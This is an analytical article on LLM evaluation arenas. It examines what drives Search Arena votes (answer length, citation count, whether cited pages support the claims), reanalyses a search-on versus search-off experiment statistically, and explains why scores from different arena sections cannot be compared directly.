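Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups. They averaged 17 words, compared with 67 for the rest. Information synthesis prompts also require facts, and the two categories together made up roughly 45% of the battles, judging from the win rates that Miroyan and colleagues report for different groups of prompts. Facts matter in other categories too, because a laptop recommendation, for example, is no use if the price is wrong.

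Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare samples of prompts from Search Arena and Text Arena. It judged 61% of the Search Arena prompts to be requests for current facts about real people, events or products, compared with 25% in Text Arena. Only 8% were requests for programming help, compared with 23% in Text Arena.

### Why a factual test doesn't predict the votes

Developers often test search-augmented models on two benchmarks from OpenAI. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with one correct answer. BrowseComp has 1,266 puzzles, each solved by finding the one thing that fits a long list of clues, such as dates and places. Both are entirely in English.

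Miroyan and colleagues ran ten of the Search Arena models, all from spring 2025, on two benchmarks. Every model scored between 89% and 93% on 500 SimpleQA questions and close to zero on BrowseComp. Although the models' scores were similar on each benchmark, voters preferred some models much more often than others. GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and won 29.3% of its battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search answered 90.6% correctly and won 66.7%.

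So voters must have been responding to something SimpleQA doesn't measure. Gemini may have given better analysis and advice, or its answers may just have looked more thorough.

### Longer answers and more links

Miroyan and colleagues added the features to the Bradley–Terry model to find out which were associated with votes, as LMSYS had done for style control. Each coefficient again corresponds to a one-standard-deviation difference in the feature. The last two columns convert the coefficients to Arena's scale and to a win rate between two otherwise equal models.

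| Feature | Coefficient | Points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 27 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 36 | 55% |
| Links to technology and coding sites | 0.073 | 13 | 52% |
| Links to community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 11 | 52% |
| Links to social media | 0.057 | 10 | 51% |
| Links to Wikipedia and similar sites | −0.071 | −12 | 48% |

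Length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups as for all prompts together, which makes sense because someone looking up a date gains little from extra paragraphs. The overall coefficient is larger than the 0.267 that LMSYS found for length alone in general chat. This doesn't necessarily mean that Search Arena voters care more about length, because one standard deviation may be a different number of words in the two settings.

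The number of citations mattered most for analysis prompts and had no significant effect for guidance prompts. Perhaps people who ask how to fix a problem judge the instructions themselves, while people who ask for an opinion on nuclear energy look for evidence that the answer was researched.

Citing more sources wasn't enough to win, though. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, apparently because they discarded irrelevant pages first, and they generally did better. In Arena's first analysis of the data, which covered about 7,000 votes up to 13 April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Perplexity's Sonar Pro with a large search setting, even though Sonar Pro cited two to three times as many sources as Google's models.

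The effects of length and citations are also hard to separate because longer answers have room for more links. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the two effects in separate regressions, so each estimate probably includes some of the other effect. In Arena's first analysis, both remained significant in a regression that included all the features.

Adjusting for length, citations and source types brought the models' scores closer together, especially those of Perplexity's three best models. But as with style control, this adjustment can remove real quality. Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its battles with the large search setting and 57.6% with the medium one. The large setting gives the model more web content to work with, which leads to more citations and may also lead to better answers. (The advantage itself needed more votes to show up. In April, the two versions had been almost even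 in direct battles.)

### Do voters dislike Wikipedia?

The negative coefficient for Wikipedia is surprising, since most people would consider it more reliable than social media. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited it and suggest that Wikipedia articles are long and broad, so they may not address the exact question, and that they can be out of date. In one battle about sports news, the voter preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia.

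If this is right, voters objected to Wikipedia only when it was a poor source for the question. Comparing questions about current events with questions about history would test this, but Miroyan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The source categories are also rough. The researchers sorted links by matching text in the web address, so the Wikipedia group includes wikiHow, and any address containing "blog" counts as a community site, even if a large company owns it. In Arena's first analysis, community sites and YouTube had positive effects, but these were no longer significant once the regression included length and citation count. These small effects are much less certain than those of length and citation count.

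*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from the same dataset and found that 9% went to news outlets. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets significantly influenced votes. However, the models rarely cited low-quality outlets, so voters had few chances to reject them.

In a summary on Arena's blog, King, Miroyan and Wu describe the pattern as a preference for "specific, trusted sources" such as YouTube, Reddit and Substack. The regression doesn't show that voters trusted those sites. An answer about a laptop that cites Reddit, for example, may win because it includes owners' experiences.

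### Do the links support the claims?

A link is useful evidence only if the page supports the claim it is cited for. Miroyan and colleagues used a five-step process to check this for a sample of answers.

1. They drew about 100 conversations from each intent category except "other".
2. They downloaded the cited pages, using transcripts for YouTube videos, and dropped conversations whose pages they couldn't retrieve. This left 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages.
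3. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into separate claims and paired each claim with the link beside it.
4. Gemini read the page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
5. The researchers counted the three kinds of pair in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, an answer might say that a landlord has 14 days to repair a boiler and link to a city's housing page. The page supports the claim if it gives 14 days, contradicts the claim if it gives seven, and is irrelevant if it is about grants for new boilers.

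The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, or about 50 and 47 points on Arena's scale. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be influenced by the mere presence of links.

This is plausible, since an irrelevant link looks like a useful one until someone opens it. If voters rarely open links, a model could gain credibility from sources that don't support its claims. But the result could have other explanations.

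One possible explanation is that voters reward answers that cover more ground. Suppose one answer about the boiler covers the deadline, withholding rent and complaining to the city, with links for all three, while the other gives only the deadline. The longer answer will have more supporting links and probably more irrelevant ones. A voter who chooses it because it covers more will raise the coefficients for both kinds of link without having looked at any of them. Miroyan and colleagues don't report a version of this regression that also adjusts for length.

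The "irrelevant" label also covers both serious and minor faults. The researchers found invented connections in this group, but also loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond the page's content. A voter who opened a page in one of the milder cases might reasonably have found it helpful. Human experts checked some of Gemini's labels, but the study reports no error rate. If Gemini marked some supporting pages as irrelevant, the two coefficients would look more similar than they should.

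The coefficients describe a typical difference between two answers, which may be several links for one kind and only one or two for the other, so nearly equal coefficients don't mean that each irrelevant link helped an answer as much as each supporting one. With 780 conversations, each coefficient probably has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so supporting links could have mattered noticeably more than irrelevant ones. Contradictions may have been too rare for their effect to show.

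Miroyan and colleagues say their analysis shows correlations, not causes. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a high Search Arena score as evidence that a model's citations are accurate.

### How careful were the voters?

To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts also judged 100 of the battles. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement would be 68% if the voter and the expert shared a judgment in 36% of battles and matched by chance in half of the rest.

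Some disagreement is reasonable because the experts hadn't written the prompts, but at 68%, many votes could still have been based on appearance. The released data are little help in checking this, because they include the links in each answer but not whether voters opened them.

Search Arena ran one randomised test of citation format. Each company's models format citations in their own way, which could reveal the company, so the platform showed some answers in their original format and others in a standard one. In Arena's first analysis, the standard format had a small positive effect, with a coefficient of 0.044, and the rankings barely changed. With more data, Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect. The look of the citations therefore matters little, but the test didn't measure whether having links matters, because both formats included them.

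### Experts reading scientific answers

Voters don't always prefer answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of its sources raised it by 1.8 points.

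This seems to contradict Search Arena, but the two studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length, for how much unique content an answer had and for the diversity of its sources, which they measured with the formula

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each paper twice, the number of citations doubles, but the diversity is still 2. The negative effect of citation count is therefore partly a dislike of answers that keep citing the same papers. Adding a new source usually raises both numbers, so its net effect could be positive or negative.

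Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. These annotators also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list of references at the end. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10 points. Readers can spot these mismatches without opening a link, which they can't do with the irrelevant pages in Search Arena.

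Both analyses are correlational, like the Search Arena study. The difference between experts and ordinary voters may also come from the subject matter, since a scientist may already know the papers and can tell whether they fit.

### Do links make people trust wrong answers?

Experiments can isolate the effect of links by showing people the same text with and without them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as immigration, vaccines and inflation, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. Those who saw links gave ratings 0.09 points higher on average than those who saw the same text without links, a small but statistically significant difference.

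For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Participants apparently didn't notice or didn't care. But this was a mild test, because only one link changed and the text stayed the same. It shows that one bad link does little to lower trust in an answer, but it doesn't show that links make false answers convincing.

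Two of Google's answers happened to contain errors. One, about fighting inflation, recommended measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation, but links still significantly increased trust in it. The other, about vaccines, gave too narrow an age range for a booster, and links had no significant effect on trust in it. So links can make a wrong answer more convincing, but two answers are too few to say how often this happens.

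In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked their own questions, which is closer to what happens in an arena. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

| Citations shown | Average trust, out of 10 |
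|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The first link accounted for most of the increase in trust, and the difference between one link and five was not significant. This makes it less likely that Search Arena's voters prefer six links to four purely because they trust the answer more. They may prefer more thorough answers, or the difference may be easier to see when two answers are side by side.

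In this experiment, relevant citations raised people's trust more than random ones did, by 0.39 points compared with about 0.13 after adjusting for demographics. Ding and colleagues say that even random citations increased trust, but their regression only weakly supports this. The regression also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

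Participants checked the citations for only 10% of the answers that had any, where checking meant hovering over a link to see its address. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no links, so a quick look was apparently enough to remove the extra trust that links gave.

Neither experiment varied whether the answer was correct, but one described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did. Participants answered eight questions with help from an AI. Its answers were correct or incorrect, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Comparing these versions can show whether sources help people catch a wrong answer or make it more convincing.

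Arena could measure how links affect its voters by hiding the links in randomly chosen answers and recording which links people open. It would have to keep those votes out of the ranking, but it has already shown that it can randomise how citations look.

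## Does a model look different in general chat and in search?

Every model in the Search Arena dataset could search the web, so the votes can't show whether searching helps. When Arena presented the section in April 2025, it left for later the questions of how well search models handle general questions and whether ordinary models can handle questions that call for a search. Miroyan and colleagues studied both in a cross-arena experiment, in which a model made for one section of the platform competes in another.

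The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, a Google model whose access to Google Search can be switched on and off. In Text Arena, they compared the version with search only against the version without it. They turned off inline citations there because visible links might have biased the votes. In Search Arena, they compared the version without search against a range of search-augmented models.

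| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Model with search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Various search models |
| Model without search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Votes for the model with search | 143 | 126 |
| Votes for the model without search | 156 | 90 |
| Votes with no winner | 245 | 99 |
| Search's share of decisive votes | 47.8% | 58.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42% to 53% | 52% to 65% |
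| Search's lead on Arena's scale | −15 points | +58 points |

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that web search does not hurt a model in general chat and may help it, while a model without search does significantly worse in a search setting. The second claim is well supported, at least for factual questions, but the first is too strong.

### Checking the p-values

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if voters had no preference overall. The paper gives 0.244 for Text Arena and 0.009 for Search Arena. Both figures match one-sided tests, which count lopsided results in only one direction (against search in Text Arena, in favor of search in Search Arena).

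A two-sided test is safer because search could plausibly have helped or hurt in general chat. The two-sided p-values are about 0.49 for Text Arena and 0.02 for Search Arena. Only the Search Arena result is still significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the evidence for it is weaker than it appeared at p = 0.009.

The votes with no winner are harder to interpret. Voters had four options, but the published results give only three totals, which add up to all the battles, so the researchers seem to have counted "both are bad" votes as ties. Votes with no winner made up 45% of the total in Text Arena and 31% in Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that the answers differed more in Search Arena. But the Text Arena battles were between two versions of one model, and such pairs tied about 9 percentage points more often in Bakshi and colleagues' analysis. The choice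 of opponents could therefore explain most of the gap.

### Which prompts favoured search?

The researchers sorted the prompts with the same GPT-4.1 labels they had used for the main dataset, and reported p-values for the categories where one side seemed to be ahead. The p-values in the table below are doubled, on the assumption that the reported ones are one-sided too. They are then multiplied by 16, the number of tests (eight intent categories in two settings), as a Bonferroni correction.

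| Setting and category | Voters favoured | Published p-value | Two-sided | Corrected for 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena, factual lookup | Search | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.38 |
| Text Arena, information synthesis | Search | 0.095 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Text Arena, text processing | No search | 0.077 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Search Arena, factual lookup | Search | 0.000058 | 0.00012 | 0.002 |
| Search Arena, information synthesis | Search | 0.092 | 0.18 | 1 |

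The correction matters because, even if there were no real differences, 16 tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 more than half the time. Only the advantage on factual lookups in Search Arena remains significant after the correction.

The Bonferroni correction is probably too strict for factual lookups in Text Arena, because it was predictable before the experiment that search would help with facts, and the Search Arena result points the same way. It's reasonable to believe that search helps with lookups in general chat too, although 544 battles don't prove it. The text-processing result has no such support, and Search Arena can't confirm or refute it because text processing makes up only 3.1% of its prompts, or about 10 of the 315 battles.

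Factual lookups also seem to account for most of the search models' lead in Search Arena. They make up 19.3% of prompts there, so probably about 60 of the battles. For 60 battles to produce such a small p-value, the search models would have had to win them by about 25 votes, and their total lead was 36. Gemini without search may have done nearly as well as the search models on all other prompts.

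To find out why voters preferred one version, Miroyan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 propose differences between the two sets of answers and had a smaller model check how common each difference was in a sample.

| Setting and category | Feature | With search | Without search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena, factual lookup | Exact dates, numbers or specifications | 54% | 41% | 0.26 |
| Text Arena, information synthesis | Precise data, names and terms | 80% | 62% | 0.18 |
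| Text Arena, text processing | Lists and headings | 56% | 74% | 0.10 |
| Search Arena, factual lookup | Long background before the answer | 83% | 72% | 0.26 |
| Search Arena, information synthesis | Stated limits and caveats | 72% | 52% | 0.05 |

The paper uses the first three rows to explain the votes: search supplies precise facts, and the version without search lays out rewritten text more neatly. Both explanations are plausible, but the differences are too uncertain to support them, especially as the researchers picked the most distinctive features from a longer list. If formatting explains the text-processing result, style control should shrink it. Miroyan and colleagues have published the Text Arena battles and their analysis code, so others could test this.

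### Why the two results measure different things

In the table of results, the 47.8% in general chat is for Gemini with search, while the 58.3% in Search Arena is for a mixture of models from several companies, all competing against Gemini without search. The gap is statistically significant, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, but it doesn't show that one model loses slightly with search in general chat and wins clearly with search in Search Arena.

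On Arena's scale, where effects add up, the two leads are roughly

Text Arena lead = value of search on chat prompts, with links hidden

Search Arena lead = value of search on search prompts + effect of visible links + (opponents' underlying strength − Gemini's underlying strength)

The last term could be large. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored 1,151 in Search Arena, about 89 points above the average of the 11 other ranked models. Without search, it was 58 points behind its opponents, or 40 if ties count as half wins. If it met those 11 models equally often, losing search and links lowered its score by roughly 130 to 150 points, which would have moved it from joint first place to eighth or ninth.

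This is a rough estimate because the battles were probably not spread evenly, but it suggests that the 58.3% understates how much search mattered in Search Arena. Many opponents were weaker models that needed their search results to beat Gemini.

Better information alone can't explain even 130 to 150 points. The prompts differed, since people in Search Arena ask far more often about current events and products. Voters' expectations also differed. Someone who opens a search tab and asks for today's exchange rate expects a current figure and will mark down a model that can't give one. In Text Arena, according to Miroyan and colleagues, people usually assume that the models are answering from memory. Finally, Gemini without search had no links, while its opponents in Search Arena did, and voters there tend to reward links even when the linked page is irrelevant.

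Hiding the links in Text Arena removed that bias, but it also removed useful information. A tenant who asks about repair deadlines might want the link to the city's housing page more than anything else in the answer. The Text Arena result therefore applies to a search model without its sources, which is not what most people use.

### Is search harmless in general chat?

"No significant difference" means that the votes are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a sizeable one. The interval of 42% to 53% corresponds to anything from a 55-point loss to a 24-point gain. If search lowered the model's rating by 40 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the drop about half the time. In November 2026, a model 40 points behind the leader of Text Arena could have ranked about ninth at best.

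To show that search is harmless, researchers must decide in advance how much harm they would accept, then rule out anything worse. Suppose they would accept search winning as little as 45% of decisive votes, a loss of about 35 points. The actual votes rule out only rates below 43%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound, so the experiment fails this test. If the two versions are really equal, an experiment would need about 620 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of passing. At the tie rate in Text Arena, that means about 1,100 battles, twice as many as the researchers collected.

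The near-even total also hides some disagreement between categories. A one-sided p-value of 0.012 on factual lookups means search led there by at least seven votes. Since search was 13 votes behind overall, it must have lost the remaining prompts by at least 20, though that deficit could be chance. The votes fit about equally well with search making no difference and with search helping on facts but hurting slightly elsewhere. The second explanation would be a reason not to leave search on for every prompt.

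Another reason to expect a result near 50% is that the experiment varied whether Gemini could search, not whether it did. If Gemini had the search tool but wrote a poem without using it, both poems came from the same model working in the same way, so the vote doesn't measure the effect of searching. The result can help someone decide whether to offer a search tool, but it doesn't measure how search results change an answer.

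Miroyan and colleagues say in their ICLR slides that search "usually" doesn't hurt, which fits the evidence better than the unqualified claim in the abstract.

### What happened on benchmarks

The researchers also ran Google's models with and without search on two benchmarks. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, search greatly improved accuracy, to around 90%. Search lowered scores on ArenaHard-v2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard test.

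So search did hurt on prompts that came from general chat. This doesn't contradict the Text Arena vote, because the ArenaHard-v2 prompts are harder than average and an AI judged the responses instead of a crowd of voters. But the conclusion that search "does not hurt" in general chat is hard to defend without qualification.

The paper then compares each benchmark's ranking of ten search models with Search Arena's. Of the 45 pairs of models, SimpleQA puts 30 in the same order as the voters did, with two more tied, and ArenaHard-v2 puts 35. Pearson's correlation between the scores, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, is 0.58 for SimpleQA and 0.84 for ArenaHard-v2. A test of general chat therefore predicted votes on search models better than a test of facts did, though with only ten models the difference could be luck.

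Search Arena and ArenaHard-v2 results differ mostly for reasoning models. With the same large search setting, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro won 67% of its battles in Search Arena and Sonar Pro won 64%. On ArenaHard-v2, Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 28% and Sonar Pro scored 43%. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that combining search with reasoning may help on Search Arena's prompts but hurt on ArenaHard-v2's.

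ArenaHard-v2 agrees with votes on Search Arena's analysis, advice and creative prompts for 37 of 45 pairs of models, and with votes on its factual lookups and information synthesis for 34. The researchers expected closer agreement on the first group because it resembles ordinary chat, but the difference is only three pairs.

Individual models' results on the two groups of prompts are a clearer sign that prompts matter. Voters used the same tab and could see the links in both cases, so this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing two arenas.

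| Model | Win rate on factual lookup and synthesis | Win rate on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Reasoning Pro, large search setting | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Sonar Pro, large search setting | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.5% | 46.1% |

Sonar Pro was well behind the two leaders on factual prompts and level with them on the rest. Its change of 7 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the ten models one could have looked at. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed more, but its result is less certain because it had fewer votes.

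### Later tests of search on and off

The closest later test is *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026). It gave four newer models the same 1,000 prompts and let each decide when to search, then repeated the prompts on which a model had searched with search disabled. Keeping the model and the prompt the same removes the two largest problems with comparing arenas.

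Search clearly improved the answers of GPT-5.3, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its effects on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched a lot, were mixed at best. The models were generally good at identifying when a search was unnecessary. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores were within one point of human annotators' only 67–77% of the time, so voters might have rated the answers differently.

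In tests with known answers, the benefit of search also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised three small models' accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points when they had to look up entries in the official list of dangerous goods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, at 538 times the cost.

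Search can also make answers worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models estimate quantities with and without search, and search improved the estimates only 40% of the time. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that test, seemed to benefit, and its gain could have been chance. The paper suggests that search disrupts models that are already strong on a subject and helps those that aren't. The experiment was preliminary, with 25 questions from each dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for one model from 2025 applies to others.

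*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes another drawback of search. Search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but less likely to respond that a question has none. The problem was worse in long conversations. A single vote on a poem or a laptop recommendation would not reveal it.

People's reactions to an interface can also depend on their purpose. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) randomly assigned people looking for live events to a chat assistant, filters or both. People browsing without a fixed goal gave lower valuations with chat, while those looking for something specific did equally well with it. Replacing the chat's older model with a newer one made no detectable difference. The experiment didn't test web access, but it shows why a comparison between two sections of a website should account for what people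 came to do.

Arena would get different prompts if it repeated its experiment today. Since early 2026, an automatic mode has sent each prompt to the section that seems to suit it, unless the visitor turns the mode off (Arena 2026, help page). Prompts that probably need the web go to Search Arena. Text Arena should therefore receive fewer of the factual lookups on which search did well in 2025, so search might do worse in a new vote there even if it had improved.

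This routing also complicates Arena's own comparison of accuracy in the two sections. In July 2026, Arena began using AI agents to check factual claims from real battles, more than 2 million of them so far. It judged 87% of claims in Text Arena to be true and 89% in Search Arena. The 2-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of search, because questions that need current facts now mostly go to Search Arena. Answers there also average nearly ten checkable claims, compared with five in Text Arena, so the average Search Arena answer contains about 1.1 false claims, compared with about 0.65 in Text Arena.

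### A test that would separate the causes

A better experiment would use one model throughout, with and without search, and vary everything else independently. For each prompt, whether it came from the chat page or the search page, Arena would show one answer from each version. It would also make two random choices:

- whether to tell the visitor beforehand that a model may search the web;
- whether to show the links in the answer that has them.

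Arena can't randomly assign people's reasons for visiting, but it can record which page each prompt came from. The votes would then go into a single regression:

log-odds that the search version wins = s + p × (prompt from search page) + e × (visitor told about search) + c × (links shown)

Each variable in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. The coefficient s is the value of searching on an ordinary chat prompt, with no announcement and no links. The other three coefficients measure how much the result changes with the kind of prompt, the visitor's expectations and the links. The opponents' strength drops out because both answers come from the same model.

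This experiment would need about 1,400 battles to measure the three main effects, if prompts came equally from the two pages. The 2025 experiment used 859. Detecting a change of 10 percentage points four times out of five takes about 390 decisive votes with a given condition and 390 without it, and each vote counts towards all the comparisons. Finding out whether links matter more on search prompts than on chat prompts would take about four times as many battles as measuring the main effects.

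Results by intent would require the most data. Each category needs its own 1,400 battles, and text processing is so rare on the search page that collecting that many at random would take about 46,000 prompts. Arena already classifies prompts before choosing a section, so it could include most text-processing requests in the experiment and only a few factual lookups. The researchers should also name the categories they care about in advance to avoid most of the correction for multiple tests.

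Arena should record whether the model searched, but it should keep the battles in which it didn't. A model searches when a question looks hard or recent, so comparing only the battles in which it searched would mix the effect of search with the effect of the kind of question. To measure how search results change an answer, Arena could force the model to search on a random selection of prompts.

Arena could test both versions against the same other models, equally often, to get results that carry over to the public ranking. If the version with search scored 90 points above those models and the version without it scored 40 below, search would add 130 points, however strong those models were.

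Arena already does something similar in Agent Arena, its section for AI agents that carry out longer tasks. It randomly assigns the main model in each session and measures outcomes such as whether the user marks the task as a success. The method is also designed to cover other components, such as tools, but so far Arena has published results only for the main model. In one week of 2026, about 35,000 Agent Arena sessions used web search. Randomly withholding the search tool from a small fraction of sessions would measure its value within days, although some users would get worse help in the meantime.

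## Can scores from different arenas be compared?

Arena calculates its Text Arena and Search Arena rankings separately, and a score means something only in relation to the other scores in the same calculation. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,501 in Text Arena, according to Codesota's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's ranking. This put it practically level with the leader. The version with web search scored 1,255 in Search Arena and ranked first there, so the 246-point difference does not mean that search made the model worse.

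### The zero point and the size of a point

Suppose models A and B compete in two arenas.

| | Arena X | Arena Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,400 | 1,150 |
| Model B | 1,300 | 1,050 |
| Chance that A beats B | 64% | 64% |

The operator of Arena Y could add 250 to every score without changing any prediction, because (a + 250) − (b + 250) = a − b. The votes determine only the differences between scores, so whoever fits the scores has to choose their overall level. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, for example, set the first model's score to 0.

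Now suppose model C enters Arena Y and scores 1,400, the same score A has in Arena X. C is 250 points ahead of A in Arena Y, so it should beat A there 81% of the time.

Two arenas can differ in both their zero point and the size of a point. One shared model is enough to correct the zero point. A scores 250 points less in Arena Y, so we could add 250 to every score there. This would put both arenas on the same scale only if points were the same size in each. If half the voters in Arena Y picked at random, A would win only 57% of the time and its lead would be 49 points instead of 100. Adding a constant to every score would not fix this, because it leaves the gaps between models unchanged. Gaps also depend on how much the models differ on each arena's prompts, which models they compete against, and how the operator handles ties and style.

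### Text Arena and Search Arena

On 25 February 2026, Search Arena ranked 22 models using 247,944 votes. According to Codesota, the leaders were Claude Opus 4.6 (1,255), Grok 4.20 (1,225), GPT-5.2 (1,219) and Gemini 3 Flash (1,218), all with search. Those would be poor scores in Text Arena. Mistral Small, a cheap model from January 2025, has a score of 1,274 on a later Arena list of good-value models.

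Claude Opus 4.6 placed high in both rankings, which is a more useful comparison than its scores, but one model is little evidence of how well the rankings agree overall. The versions of the model also differed between the arenas. Text Arena listed it with and without extended thinking, and these versions scored 1,502 and 1,501, so extra reasoning made no detectable difference to votes there. It could still matter in search.

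Matching model versions across arenas has become harder because developers now offer several reasoning settings for each model. Arena added eight models to Search Arena on 13 October 2026, and its changelog shows that some of them had entered Text Arena with a different setting.

| Model | Setting in Text Arena | Setting in Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Medium |
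| Claude Opus 5 | High and Max | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | Max |
| GPT-6 Sol | Max | Max |
| GPT-6 Luna | Max | Max |

If Claude Opus 5.5 ranked lower in Search Arena than in Text Arena, the lower reasoning setting could be the reason. The GPT-6 models allow a cleaner comparison, although access to the web still differs.

Rankings can differ even when the models' tools stay the same. Within Text Arena's votes, Jung and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the overall ranking and the ranking for simple queries and quick facts, the third lowest of their 53 categories. Someone who wants a model for looking things up can therefore expect a somewhat different order from the overall ranking, even before search adds links and fresh information.

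### Shared models as anchors

Text Arena has more models in common with WebDev, the section where models build web pages. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives scores for 16–22 November 2026 but warns readers not to compare them across sections. Five models appear in both of its tables with the same name and setting.

| Model | Text Arena | WebDev | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
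| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ± 10 | 1,769 ± 15 | 242 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1,513 ± 9 | 1,765 ± 14 | 252 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,488 ± 4 | 1,659 ± 6 | 171 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,484 ± 4 | 1,670 ± 12 | 186 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1,482 ± 8 | 1,683 ± 9 | 201 |

The numbers in the last column range from 171 to 252, which is far more variation than the margins of error can explain. They would be about the same in every row if the two sections differed only in their zero points.

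Stretching the scale as well as shifting it works better for these five models. The best straight line is

WebDev score ≈ 1,709 + 2.5 × (Text Arena score − 1,499)

and it comes within 23 points of each of them. But it fails badly for Anthropic's models. It predicts 1,727 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,720 for Claude Fable 5.2, which would leave both outside WebDev's top ten. They actually scored 1,819 and 1,824 and took the first two places.

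Different settings may explain part of this. Claude Opus 5.5 ran on High in Text Arena and Max in WebDev, so it may have had more time to reason about web pages. But Claude Fable 5.2 ran on Max in Text Arena and xHigh in WebDev, so if Max is the highest setting, as its name suggests, Fable did better in WebDev with less reasoning. The likelier explanation is that Anthropic's models are especially good at building web pages, or at building ones that voters like, which no conversion formula based on other companies' models could have predicted.

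The order of the five shared models agrees only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Both Gemini models lead in both sections, but the other three appear in reverse order, and that reversal may not be real. In Text Arena, Kimi K3 is only 6 points ahead of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a margin of about 9 on the gap, while in WebDev it trails by 24 points, with a margin of about 11. Kimi K3.1 Pro could easily be better in both. Rank correlations among closely matched models are often low for this reason, so it helps to check the intervals before concluding that two groups of voters disagree.

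The clearest reversal is between Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini leads by 21 points in Text Arena and trails by 50 in WebDev, and both gaps exceed their margins of error. Someone choosing between the two should look at the section closest to their work and check which setting it used.

Labels can also change. IT之家 lists Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) third in the following week's ranking, with 1,512 points. Neon (High) had been third with 1,513. Arena may have changed the name rather than the model.

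### Gaps and win rates

Score gaps are easier to compare as win rates. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Kimi K3 by 39 points in Text Arena and 110 in WebDev, which correspond to winning 56% and 65% of the time. WebDev voters therefore prefer Carbon more consistently. We can't tell from the gap whether Carbon's advantage is larger there or voters find web pages easier to judge, since they can see at once that a button doesn't work.

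Direct votes between the same two models are better still, because they don't depend on the other competitors or on how well a single score describes each model. A result of 60 wins in 100 votes means the same thing in any two arenas, as long as both leave ties out of the count. But the models and settings must be the same in both arenas, and in the Gemini experiment the opponents were different.

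### Code editors and images

Copilot Arena, a 2025 research project, ran battles inside a code editor. As programmers worked, an extension showed them two possible continuations of their code, and they chose one. The researchers found that the resulting ranking differed from those of existing evaluations.

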